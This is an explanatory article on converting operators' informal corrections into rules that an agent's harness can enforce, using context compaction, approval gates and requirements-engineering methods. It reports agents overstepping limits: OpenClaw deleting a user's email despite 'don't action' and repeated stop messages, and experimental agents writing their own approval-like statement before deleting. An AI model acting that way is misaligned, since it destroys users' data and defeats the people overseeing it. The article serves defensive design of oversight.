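# Turning informal operator corrections into precise, enforceable constraints on AI agents

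## Why a correction is not yet a constraint

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading and sending email, editing files, or running commands on a server. The person who runs or supervises the agent is its operator. Operators who see an agent do something wrong tend to object with a free-text message, called a correction, such as "ask me first" or "never do that again". Corrections often fail because an agent can store the sentence, repeat it on request and still do the same thing in a later task. To prevent that reliably, someone has to turn the correction into a rule precise enough for ordinary software to test while the agent works. Several fields older than language models study parts of this problem. Program synthesis studies how to derive a program from examples or a loose description, requirements engineering studies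 how to turn a client's wishes into a specification, and preference elicitation studies which questions bring out what a person wants.

### How an agent runs

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold, carries out the actions that text requests. The harness sends the model the task and descriptions of the available tools, such as one that lists emails or one that executes a command on a server. When the model's output contains a tool call, which gives a tool's name and arguments, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. The trace is the record of the agent's actions in order, with their arguments and results.

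The model proposes each action and the harness executes it, so other code can inspect a proposed action and block it before it runs. A point in the run where this can happen is called a hook.

The model carries nothing from one step to the next except the text it receives, which can't exceed a maximum length called the context window. Long tasks outgrow this window, so the harness makes room by compaction. It has a model, usually the same one, summarize the work so far, and continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) notes that most harnesses do this once the window is about 90 to 95% full. The full history may still exist on disk, but the model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) attributes this failure mode to compaction itself.

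Many agents also keep memory in text files that the harness loads into the context window when a session starts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, operators write CLAUDE.md files, and the model writes "auto memory" notes for itself from the corrections and preferences it encounters. After a compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, so instructions in that file survive. An instruction that the operator typed only into the conversation may be lost, so Anthropic advises moving it into the file.

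### The Yue incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, and "don't action until I tell you to" (posts reproduced in Willison, 23 February 2026). She then watched it empty the inbox. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on the user's own computer and acts on the user's behalf without waiting for a prompt (Krebs on Security, 2026). Yue had tried it for weeks on a small "toy" inbox before giving it her real one.

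OpenClaw began deleting anyway. Yue's screenshots show three minutes of messages from her, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes. The agent later reported that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

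Yue blamed compaction. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger it and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Her explanation fits OpenClaw's *Compaction* documentation, which describes a harness that replaces older turns with a summary, keeps recent messages intact and by default does not notify the user. An instruction from the start of a long job is therefore among the first things at risk. This is still Yue's own diagnosis, and she did not present it as complete. Before the incident she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in OpenClaw's files, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she may have missed something and had not yet figured that part out.

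The agent's later reply to Yue is poor evidence of what was in its context window during the deletions. When Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This seems to contradict her account, but her question had restated the instruction, so the model could have given that answer whether or not the summary had kept it.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from an experiment modelled on the incident. The researchers gave an agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The mailbox came to about 157,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the harness compacted the conversation at 100,000. The researchers then continued 20 compacted sessions five times each, using a different phrase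 each time, such as "Keep going.", and none of the phrases approved a deletion. The agent had deleted nothing in these sessions before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted email in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary had dropped the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

That result comes from one fairly weak model in one mailbox, and stronger models lose less. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction, and found that the next summary preserved 81% of them. (A second AI judge, from a different model family, put the losses at about 25% instead of 19%.) Summaries dropped only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue.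 The agent can also reread the half-built product on disk, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. If they are right, corrections are especially exposed, since most of them concern how to work or what to leave alone.

### Why the "hard rule" was still guidance

According to The Daily Star, the agent also told Yue that it had saved a hard rule to its memory requiring it to present its plan and get her approval before acting. It promised that nothing of the kind would happen again. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* identifies the memory file as MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction. The new rule would therefore carry over to later sessions, unlike the original instruction, which had existed only in the chat.

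A rule is a statement of what the agent must or must not do, with its scope, conditions and exceptions. Guidance is a rule that the agent receives as text, with nothing outside the agent testing whether it complies. A check is a procedure that uses evidence from the trace to report whether the agent followed the rule, and a constraint is a rule whose check can stop, delay or send back the agent's action. Yue's "hard rule" was guidance. The harness would load the note and the model would read it, but if the model then proposed a deletion without approval, the note itself could not block the command.

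In a further condition of the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, where the model was unlikely to miss it. Sessions with deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. The experiment had no approval gate, so every delete call went through. Reminders help, but they don't prevent every violation. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between remembering and complying in coding agents.

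The companies and projects that build these tools acknowledge that written instructions don't guarantee compliance. Anthropic's documentation describes memory files as "context, not enforced configuration". For anything that must never happen, Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) calls a written instruction "the wrong tool" because the model will follow it most of the time but can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains planted instructions. OpenClaw labels the safety text in its own system prompt "advisory" and refers operators who want hard enforcement to other mechanisms. One of these, described in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documentation, lets a command run on the host machine only if the policy and a list of permitted commands both allow it and, where the operator has required it, the user approves. Yue's screenshots show the agent running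 commands of this kind. Requiring her approval for each one would have blocked any she didn't approve, however badly the summary had garbled her instruction.

Enforcement from outside has a weakness too: code responds only to the inputs it covers, and people in a hurry don't choose their words to match. The incident may include an example. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but the messages in her screenshots were longer, such as "Stop don't do anything". If the readers were right, Yue had a reliable way to stop the agent, but her wording didn't trigger it.

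### The running example

An invented incident, smaller than Yue's, will serve from here on. An operator asks an agent to free disk space on a server that hosts a web application. The agent looks for large folders and runs one command:

`rm -rf /srv/app/cache /srv/app/uploads`

The command `rm -rf` deletes folders and their contents without a confirmation prompt and without moving them to a trash folder. The cache held temporary files that the application can rebuild, but the uploads folder held files from customers that had no backup. The operator writes, "Never do that again."

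The trace of this session contains the command, the two folder names and the result. The deletion was a disaster because of whose files they were and because no other copy existed, and the trace may well contain neither fact. The operator knows both but left them out of the four-word message.

Suppose, only for illustration, that the operator meant nothing more than "leave the uploads folder alone". The correction could then end up in any of these forms:

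| Form | What exists | What happens when the agent next proposes `rm -rf /srv/app/uploads` |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered correction | The sentence "Never do that again", in the chat or a memory file | The command runs unless the model connects "that" with the new command and holds back |
| Guidance | The text "Do not delete /srv/app/uploads", in the context window | The model will probably hold back; if it does not, the command runs |
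| Constraint | Code that reads each command before the harness executes it | The harness refuses the command, whatever the model proposed |

The "that" in the remembered sentence refers to a command a few lines earlier. Once compaction removes those lines, the sentence may remain without the command it refers to. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with their tool, which copies lasting instructions into a separate list that compaction doesn't affect. The tool has to read the agent's preceding message as well as the user's, because phrases like "do that going forward" make no sense alone. The list kept more than 90% of the instructions in their three test settings, but it is still only text for the model to read.

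A constraint can also fail by precisely specifying the wrong thing. Code that checks only for the exact path `/srv/app/uploads` would allow `rm -rf /srv/app`, which deletes the uploads along with everything else. Code that refuses every `rm` would protect the customers' files but also stop the agent from clearing the cache, which is a reasonable way to do its job.

### From sentence to constraint

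Getting from the operator's four words to a check that stops the right commands takes several steps. Zhou and colleagues built a system that automates much of the route: it judges whether a correction should outlast the current task, works out the behavior, scope, conditions and exceptions, compares the result with existing rules, and prepares a check where it can validate one. Whether software or a person does the work, the steps are these:

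1. Interpret the sentence. Someone has to decide what "that" refers to and what the operator objected to about it.
2. Set the scope, which is the set of situations in which the rule applies. It might cover one folder, one server or every machine the operator runs.
3. Narrow the candidates. Several different rules fit a single incident, and further examples or a question to the operator can eliminate some of them.
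4. Write the remaining rule formally, in a notation that leaves a program nothing to guess.
5. Test it on old traces and on made-up cases, including harmless commands that it ought to let through.
6. Enforce it by attaching the check to a hook where the harness can still refuse the action. If no reliable check exists, the rule stays guidance.
7. Revise it when the operator corrects the agent again, without losing what earlier corrections had established.

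The numbered steps do not always run in order. If the rule blocks a harmless command in testing, somebody may have written the formal version badly, but they may equally have misread the operator at the start, in which case the work goes back to the first step.

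## What a correction leaves unsaid

The operator in the running example wrote "Never do that again" after the agent ran `rm -rf /srv/app/cache /srv/app/uploads`. At least five different rules fit those four words, and the letters A to E stand for them from here on. Here is how each rule would treat four actions that the agent might propose later:

| Reading | Delete only the uploads folder | Delete only the cache | Delete a temporary file that the agent wrote and can write again | Email every customer |
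|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: never run that exact command | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| B: never delete the uploads folder | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| C: never delete files the agent did not create | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| D: never delete files without asking first | Ask | Ask | Ask | Allow |
| E: never do anything irreversible without asking first | Ask | Allow | Allow | Ask |

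All five would have blocked the original command or held it for approval, so the incident doesn't help distinguish them. They differ a good deal in what they allow afterwards. Under A, the agent may delete the uploads as long as it uses a separate command. Under C, it isn't even allowed to clear the cache, because the application wrote those files.

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies written requirements for short programs, but its definition of ambiguity also suits rules that software will check. A requirement is ambiguous if it has two plausible interpretations, I and J, and at least one input x for which `F_I(x) ≠ F_J(x)`, where `F_I(x)` is the output that interpretation I calls for when the input is x. For an agent's rule, x is a proposed action and the output is allow, refuse or ask. Any two rows of the table differ in at least one column, so the correction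 is ambiguous by this definition. If two wordings give the same answer for every action the agent could take, nobody needs to choose between them.

### Five gaps in four words

Requirements engineers have long dealt with this problem, since clients mostly describe the software they want in ordinary language. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) catalogues the linguistic sources of ambiguity in software requirements and legal contracts. Much of the catalogue applies to corrections.

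The largest gap is what "that" refers to. Berry and colleagues give the example "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze", where "they" could be the trucks or the roads. The operator's "that" is harder to resolve because it refers to an event, not a noun. It can also mean either a single thing or a kind of thing, just as "I like this jacket" can be about one jacket or about a model. If the operator meant the single command, the rule is A. Otherwise, someone still has to decide which kind of action the operator meant. The same command deleted the uploads, deleted other people's files, deleted files, and did something irreversible, and each of readings B to E matches one of these descriptions. The handbook's usual remedy for a loose "this" is to add a noun. "Never do that deletion again" would probably exclude E, but A to D would remain.

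A negative correction leaves even more unsaid. Berry and colleagues observe that "He does not bring his dog" leaves open what happens instead. He may bring his cat, he may feed the dog, or someone else may bring it. Likewise, an operator who tells an agent not to delete the uploads folder may want it to delete a different folder, archive the uploads instead, or leave the decision to a person. Each of these leads to a different rule.

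The force of a correction is whether it forbids an action outright or only without permission. B and C are outright bans, while D and E let the agent go ahead once it has asked. People say "never" for both. (Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, "don't action until I tell you to", was not ambiguous in this way.) If the operator meant D but the software enforces C, the agent will refuse to remove an old log folder even when the operator tells it to. With the reverse mistake, one careless approval can destroy the files.

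The correction also has no clear duration. "Again" extends it beyond the present moment, but the operator may have meant the rest of this task, this project, or all future work. An operator halfway through setting up backups might want B only until the uploads are backed up.

The addressee is whoever has to follow the rule. The operator typed the message to one agent in one session, but may have meant it for later sessions too, for any helper agents it starts, or for every agent with access to the server. Even the word "all" can be ambiguous. Berry and colleagues point out that "All lights in the room are connected to a single switch" can describe one shared switch or one switch per light, and they recommend "each" for statements about the members of a group individually. "All agents need an approval before deleting files" is ambiguous in the same way, since a single approval might cover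 every agent.

Finally, a correction may leave its exceptions unstated. Berry and colleagues note that very few universal statements about the world are true without exception, and a rule with "never" in it is a universal statement. An operator who means D probably does not want to be asked about every temporary file. One who means B may still have to delete a customer's uploads when that customer closes an account. Adding the exception with "only" can create a new ambiguity. "Only delete the cache when the disk is full" could mean that when the disk is full, the agent may delete the cache and nothing else, or that the agent must not delete the cache until the disk is full. The handbook's example, "I only nap after lunch", has the same ambiguity.

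A correction can leave some questions open without harm. Berry and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from generality and vagueness. "Cousin" is general because a speaker can use it without deciding whether it means a man or a woman. "Bank" is ambiguous because it can mean a riverside or a business, and speaker and listener have to pick the same meaning. "Tall" is vague because some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not. "The uploads folder" in B is general about the size and age of the files, and the rule works without settling either. "That" is ambiguous, so someone has to choose a meaning. "Irreversible" in E is vague. A cache that the application rebuilds in ten minutes is replaceable and a customer's only copy of a photograph is not, but a search index that takes three weeks to rebuild is a borderline case.

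Readers often take the first meaning that comes to mind for the only one, which Berry and colleagues call unconscious disambiguation. They retell a case in which engineers were required to shut off the pumps if the water in a tank stayed above 100 meters for more than four seconds. The water level could be the average, median, root mean square or minimum over those seconds. The engineers assumed the minimum without realizing that they had a choice, so large, fast waves could let the water rise dangerously high without triggering the shutoff, because the level kept dipping below the limit. Berry and his colleagues admit that they missed the ambiguity too, because they did not know that the tank had waves. Anyone who interprets the operator's correction from the trace alone is in a similar position, since the trace may not show that the uploads had no backup.

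Coding agents often misread people. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, found that the agent had acted on a wrong interpretation of the request in about 27% of the episodes of misalignment between agent and developer, and had violated an explicit constraint in about 38%. An episode could count in more than one category. Better interpretation would help with the misreadings, but preventing violations of explicit constraints requires enforcement.

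### Whether the operator wants a lasting rule

Before anyone works out what the rule is, they have to decide whether the operator wanted one. Operators also give instructions for the current task, grant one-time exceptions, report errors and vent. The wording can mislead in each case:

| Message | Most likely meaning | Why it is easy to misread |
|---|---|---|
| "I told you last week that I want to see the list first." | Lasting correction | It sounds like a complaint about the past and contains no "always" or "from now on" |
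| "Don't touch the uploads, I'm still copying them." | Instruction for this task | It has the form of a ban, but the reason for it ends with the copying |
| "You can delete the uploads, I have a copy." | One-time exception | It could pass for the withdrawal of reading B |
| "The customers' pictures are gone again." | Report of an error | "Again" suggests that the agent repeated an offense, but a failing disk would have the same effect |
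| "Why would anybody do that?" | Annoyance | It may also be a real question, or an objection that the operator expects the agent to act on |

Several research teams have had to make such distinctions to label real conversations. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions, uses a language model to sort users' messages into corrections, rejections, failure reports and messages that don't push back at all. Its "correction" label covers only messages that supply a fix, missing information or a new direction. A rejection only refuses or undoes what the agent did. A failure report means that something is broken, whereas a user can reject a result that works. "Never do that again" would probably count as a rejection, because it contains no fix. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses a similar scheme, with a separate label for users who interrupt the agent, and its labelling instructions include a warning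 that a question can be pushback.

These labels record how the user reacted, but not how long the user's wish should last. Benchmarks for agent memory address duration. The labelling rules of *DyadMem* (2026) treat a message that begins "from now on you" as something to remember, and exclude conclusions that matter for only one task, such as the price of today's cheapest flight. *MemBubble* (2026) excludes one-off requests from its list of stable preferences and records a time scope for each preference. Zhou and colleagues similarly keep task-specific instructions out of their system's lasting rules. An agent needs to judge both the reaction and the duration. It may well be right to label "Don't touch the uploads, I'm still copying them" as pushback, but if it stored the message as a permanent rule, it could still be refusing to clean up that folder a year later.

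### Rewriting the rule with a sentence template

One way to expose the gaps is to restrict how people write rules. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, proposed a set of sentence templates for this in 2009 at the engine maker Rolls-Royce. Every requirement takes this general form:

`<optional preconditions> <optional trigger> the <system name> shall <system response>`

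The preconditions have to hold before the trigger counts, and the system must respond if and only if both are true. From this form come five templates:

- A requirement with no condition is always active: "The control system shall prevent engine overspeed."
- "When" introduces an event that sets off the response.
- "If ... then" does the same for an unwanted event, such as a fault.
- "While" limits the requirement to a certain state, such as being in flight.
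- "Where" limits it to systems that have a certain feature.

Writers can combine the keywords. One of the paper's examples uses "while" and "if/then" to block a pilot's command that would be catastrophic in the air: while the aircraft is in flight, if reverse thrust is commanded, then the control system shall inhibit it.

Reading C fits the simplest template:

> The agent shall not delete any file that the agent did not create.

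Reading D needs two sentences, one for asking and one for waiting:

> When the agent proposes to delete a file, the harness shall ask the operator to approve the deletion. The harness shall block the deletion until the operator approves it.

The split shows a flaw in the original wording of D. An agent that asks and then deletes without waiting for the answer has technically asked first. One agent in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment did this. The second sentence rules it out.

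The template also requires the writer to describe what "that" refers to, because the word alone makes no sense in the response slot. The response sets how strict the rule is, since C now bans the deletion and D makes it wait. The system name partly settles who the rule is addressed to. If the name is "the agent", as in C, the sentence may remain guidance, but if it is "the harness", the sentence has to become a constraint.

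The individual words are still ambiguous. "Delete" might or might not include overwriting a file, emptying it or moving it to the trash. In C, "create" might or might not include downloading a file or running a program that writes one. In D, an approval might cover one file or a batch of 500, and it might or might not still be valid if the batch changes after the operator sees it.

Writing a correction in EARS can even make a missing duration or exception harder to notice. EARS has optional clauses for both, such as "While the uploads have no backup" or "Where the server holds customer data", but a sentence without them is complete and always active. An operator who never thought about duration therefore ends up with a permanent rule that looks deliberate. C and D are also both well-formed requirements now, and at least one of them is wrong, but no template can show which one the operator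 meant.

The original test of EARS had a similar result. Mavin and colleagues rewrote the 36 requirements in the engine control section of a European certification standard, with specialists explaining the text's purpose. The 36 became 47 because many clauses had contained several requirements, and the average length fell from 36.9 words to 25.6. The team counted eight kinds of problem before and after. Five disappeared, including needless complexity and untestable requirements, while the other three, ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness, became less common. The team attributes the remaining ambiguity to unwritten preconditions that readers had inferred. Unwritten preconditions are also the main problem with "Never do that again". The study was small, judging vagueness was partly subjective, and the team had developed the templates on the same text it used to test them.

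Later evidence favors templates but is limited. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 133 studies of templates and other restricted forms of language. Most of the approaches had either no validation or only examples showing that the idea could work. The review also summarizes some stronger studies. Großer and colleagues scored five well-known templates against 39 rules drawn from standards and guidelines, and found that four improved the requirements. In an earlier review of 51 studies, Anuar and colleagues concluded that templates improve quality, especially by reducing ambiguity.

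All of this concerns people who set out to write requirements. An operator who has just lost customers' files will not fill in a template, so someone else, or a language model, would have to do it afterwards and guess at what the operator left out. Berry and colleagues recommend reading an interpretation back to the person who wrote the original, which they count among the most effective ways to find ambiguities but also among the more expensive. An agent would do this by asking the operator to confirm its interpretation.

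### How well language models notice ambiguity

A model that rewrites corrections as constraints should at least notice when a sentence has more than one meaning. Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, tested ten Claude and GPT models on 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three evaluators had first agreed on which of nine quality criteria each requirement broke. Each model then judged the set 100 times, using a simple prompt without examples. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, found a median of 33% of the problems and reported a problem in 11% of the cases where there was none. It missed half of the ambiguous requirements and flagged a third of the clear ones as ambiguous.

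Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5, from August 2025, found 47% of the problems, but GPT-5.5, from April 2026, found 30%. The figures for ambiguity come from only 13 requirements, so they depend on a handful of sentences, and a better prompt might raise them. When checking whether requirements accurately represented the needs behind them, Opus 4.7 missed a median of 89% of the violations, even with a description of the project. A model that turns a correction into a rule has to make the same judgment, often with less background. Zhou and colleagues' system keeps a rule inactive while its meaning or scope is unresolved, but this precaution works only if the model detects the problem.

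Older models tended to err in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,304 programming tasks and wrote four ambiguous versions of each, including some with an unclear "it". When they asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 whether a text was ambiguous, only about half of the texts the models flagged were ambiguous. In a set split evenly between clear and ambiguous texts, a model would get the same score by flagging everything. The models also had trouble locating the ambiguity. In one part of the benchmark, Claude 3.5 flagged 73% of the grammatical ambiguities without identifying the words responsible. An operator needs to know which word is unclear and what it could mean, for example that "that" could refer to the folder or to the act of deleting.

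Yang and colleagues left out pragmatic ambiguity, where the meaning depends on the situation and on what the reader knows, because it seldom occurs in requirements for short programs. But it is very common in corrections. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, Nair and Anish (2026) tested four small models on pragmatic ambiguity in two requirements documents. The best, GPT-4o-mini, found about three quarters of the cases, and they still have an analyst confirm each proposed rewording. In *ClarifySTL* (2026), detectors trained specifically to spot vague and ambiguous requirements did better than general models relying on their own knowledge, and better than people without expertise.

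Another option is to compare how different readers interpret a sentence instead of asking whether it is ambiguous. Berry and colleagues cite a test in which ten people each interpret the same sentence, and any disagreement counts as a sign of ambiguity. Software can imitate this by having a model write the rule several times. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that disagreement alone is a weak signal. On one part of the benchmark, ambiguity doubled the share of GPT-4's program pairs that behaved differently, from 14% to 28%. But when they compared programs from different models on another part, 51% of the pairs behaved differently even on the clear requirements, and ambiguity raised this only to 57%. Where the versions differ is more informative. If one version of the operator's rule forbids clearing the cache and another allows it, the choice between C and B is still open.

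## How far a correction should reach

Readings B to E of "Never do that again" differ mainly in reach. B protects one folder, while E covers everything the agent can't undo. A rule can reach too far or not far enough, and we can measure both errors using sets. Let O be the set of future actions that the operator would object to, and R the set of actions that the rule blocks, where blocking includes holding an action until the operator approves it.

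A rule overgeneralizes if R contains actions outside O, because it stops things the operator would have been happy with. It undergeneralizes if O contains actions outside R, because it lets through things the operator did not want. The same rule can do both. Two fractions measure the errors:

`precision = |O ∩ R| / |R|`

`recall = |O ∩ R| / |O|`

The vertical bars denote the number of members in a set, and `O ∩ R` is the set of actions in both O and R. Precision is the share of blocked actions that the operator would object to, so overgeneralization lowers it. Recall is the share of objectionable actions that the rule blocks, so undergeneralization lowers it.

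### Scoring the readings

Suppose that the agent later proposes ten actions, all without approval, and that the operator would object to four of them:

| Proposed action | Operator objects | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the uploads folder again | Yes | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Delete a folder of customer exports | Yes | Allow | Block | Block | Block |
| Drop a database table | Yes | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
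| Overwrite a configuration file that has no backup | Yes | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Delete the agent's own temporary files | No | Allow | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Empty the cache | No | Allow | Block | Block | Allow |
| Send customers a routine notice | No | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Revoke an expired access key | No | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Submit the monthly usage report to the hosting company | No | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
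| Restart the web application | No | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

E blocks the notice, the key and the report because the agent can't take any of them back. Counting the blocks gives these scores:

| Rule | Objectionable actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: never delete the uploads folder | 1 of 4 | 0 | 1/1 = 100% | 25% |
| C: never delete files the agent did not create | 2 of 4 | 1 | 2/3 = 67% | 50% |
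| D: never delete files without asking first | 2 of 4 | 2 | 2/4 = 50% | 50% |
| E: never do anything irreversible without asking first | 4 of 4 | 3 | 4/7 = 57% | 100% |

Reading A would block none of the ten, so its recall would be zero and its precision undefined.

In the table, "delete" does not include overwriting a file. If it did, C and D would also protect the configuration file, and their recall would rise from 50% to 75%.

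The best rule depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which precision and recall don't measure. Suppose that each missed action does harm m and each false block does harm f. The total harm is 3m for B, 2m + f for C, 2m + 2f for D and 3f for E. E does the least harm if a miss is worse than a false block, and B does if a false block is worse. When a miss means losing customers' data and a false block means answering a question, E is better by a wide margin.

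Real mistakes vary more in how often they happen and how much trouble they cause. Emptying the cache is the only harmless action that C blocks, but the agent may have to do it every night. A false block is also more trouble under C than under D, because the operator can approve the action under D but has to change the rule under C. The example's biggest simplification is that it starts from a complete list of what the operator would object to. Nobody has that list in practice, although further examples can supply parts of it.

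### Why a fixed rule misfits its purpose somewhere

Even a careful author may be unable to make R equal to O. Legal philosophers have argued about a similar question since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart discussed an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. Schauer (2008) reconstructs the debate in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Hart held that such a rule has a core of clear cases, such as ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that a group of patriots wants to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose.

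Schauer thinks another of Fuller's examples makes the point better. A station bans sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a delayed train. One could argue that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, but the passenger is undeniably asleep. A more precise definition of "vehicle" would settle the roller skates case, but no definition of "sleep" would help the passenger, because the rule's wording is already clear and gives a bad result.

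The general argument comes from Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, summarizes it, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A rule applies to a class of cases, which it picks out by features that its author chose in advance. An instruction about a single event is a command, not a rule.
2. The rule serves a purpose, and the chosen features often match that purpose only roughly. A minimum driving age of 16 exists to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but some people of 15 would drive responsibly and some of 17 do not.
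3. Even if the features match the purpose in every case the author thought of, a case may turn up that nobody could have imagined.
4. Following a rule means applying it even where it misfits. People who drop the rule whenever its purpose points the other way are using it as a rule of thumb, and are really deciding each case by the purpose.

Anyone who fixes a rule in advance and insists on it should therefore expect it to eventually stop something harmless or allow something harmful.

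This is expected but not certain. Schauer makes an exception for closed sets, which can't gain new members. A rule that listed the right folders could fit its purpose forever if the folders on a server never changed, but they do. Suppose an upgrade moves the customers' files to `/srv/app/media` and leaves an outdated copy in `/srv/app/uploads`. Reading B now stops the agent from deleting a useless copy and lets it delete the only good one, although the wording is as clear as before.

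### Why keep a rule that is sometimes wrong

In a review of the book, DeCew points out that Schauer does not consider such rules defective. A misfit only raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

The usual reason for keeping a rule that sometimes causes pointless refusals is predictability. An operator who knows that the harness will refuse any deletion of the uploads folder can leave the agent running overnight, and may gladly accept those refusals in return. Schauer agrees that predictability sometimes matters but thinks people often overstate its importance. He relies more on two other arguments, one about errors and one about power.

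The argument about errors is that without a rule, someone has to use judgment, and judgment also fails. A fair comparison weighs the total harm from cases the rule fits badly against the total harm from mistakes people make when they are free to depart from it. If those mistakes would do more harm, the rule is better even though it will sometimes give the wrong answer. Schauer doesn't claim that the comparison always favors the rule. In the running example, the agent had no rule about the uploads and relied on its own judgment, and the customers lost their files as a result.

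The argument about power concerns who may change a rule, not who may apply it. Schauer imagines a police officer who wants to tap a phone without the court order that the law requires. The officer may be right that this tap would do more good than harm. Schauer would still hesitate to let the officer rewrite the rule, since an officer with that power would also use it when wrong. Likewise, the operator should be able to change B after the upgrade. If the agent could change B by itself, it could also make an exception when that would do the most harm.

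It still makes sense to give an agent some latitude, but only to be more careful than the rule requires. Schauer observes that letting a guide dog into a restaurant despite a "No dogs allowed" sign seems a smaller liberty than extending the ban to bears and pigs, though he adds that the comparison depends on which mistakes one fears more. For destructive commands, narrowing the rule is the greater liberty. The operator loses a minute if the agent extends B to the customer exports and asks before deleting them, but customers may lose their files if it narrows B because the uploads look like duplicates.

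### Storing the reason with the rule

An agent has to know what a rule is for to extend it sensibly. Suppose the operator adds an explanation, and the stored rule becomes "Never delete the uploads folder, because it holds data that nobody could restore." Judging the ten actions by this reason alone works better than using any of the readings. All four objectionable actions destroy data that nobody could restore, and none of the six harmless ones does, so precision and recall are both 100%.

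That score holds only if whoever applies the reason knows which data somebody could restore. The agent in the running example either did not know this or ignored it. B is cruder, but applying it requires only the folder's path.

Letting the reason override the wording is also a problem in principle, because the wording is then no longer a rule in Schauer's sense and the operator is back to relying on the agent's judgment. Schauer also notes that a rule's purpose can fail to match a deeper purpose, just as a rule can fail to match its purpose. For example, the stored reason would allow the agent to delete uploads that have a backup, even if restoring them took the application offline for two days, but the operator presumably cares that customers can get at their files.

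The reason is worth storing even if the wording stays in force. It can lead the agent to ask about the customer exports, which B does not cover. After the upgrade, whoever revises B could see from it that the rule should now protect `/srv/app/media`. But the agent shouldn't use it to justify deleting the uploads.

A guessed reason is riskier than a stated one. In the running example, software could infer from the trace that the operator was worried about the size of the deletion, or about the `-f` flag. Zhou and colleagues guard against such guesses by requiring their system to ground each learned requirement in the user's own words. The four-word correction contains no reason, so the operator would have to supply one.

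It is also unclear how well models can extend a preference to new cases. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 invented users, each with ten preferences that came up in conversation and three that never came up but followed from the others. For instance, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may want cleaning supplies of the same kind. The models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had additional difficulty with these unstated preferences, so they undergeneralized in the sense used here.

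### Training a model to keep feedback in its place

An influential early attempt to limit the reach of feedback changed the model itself. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, noticed that models given an instruction such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" also changed how they wrote other things. Their method, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), starts from one sentence of feedback and collects three kinds of prompt. GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and a general dataset supplies the out-of-scope ones. In one of their examples, the feedback asks the model to answer specific Python coding questions with nothing but code. The last column of this table adds counterparts for reading B:

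| Kind of prompt | Example from the paper | What should happen to the answer | Counterpart for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope: the feedback applies | "How can I implement backprop in Python?" | It changes | `rm -rf /srv/app/uploads` |
| Near-scope: similar topic or wording, but the feedback does not apply | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | It stays the same | `grep "rm -rf /srv/app/uploads" deploy.log`, which only searches a log for that text |
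| Out-of-scope: unrelated | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | It stays the same | Restarting the web application |

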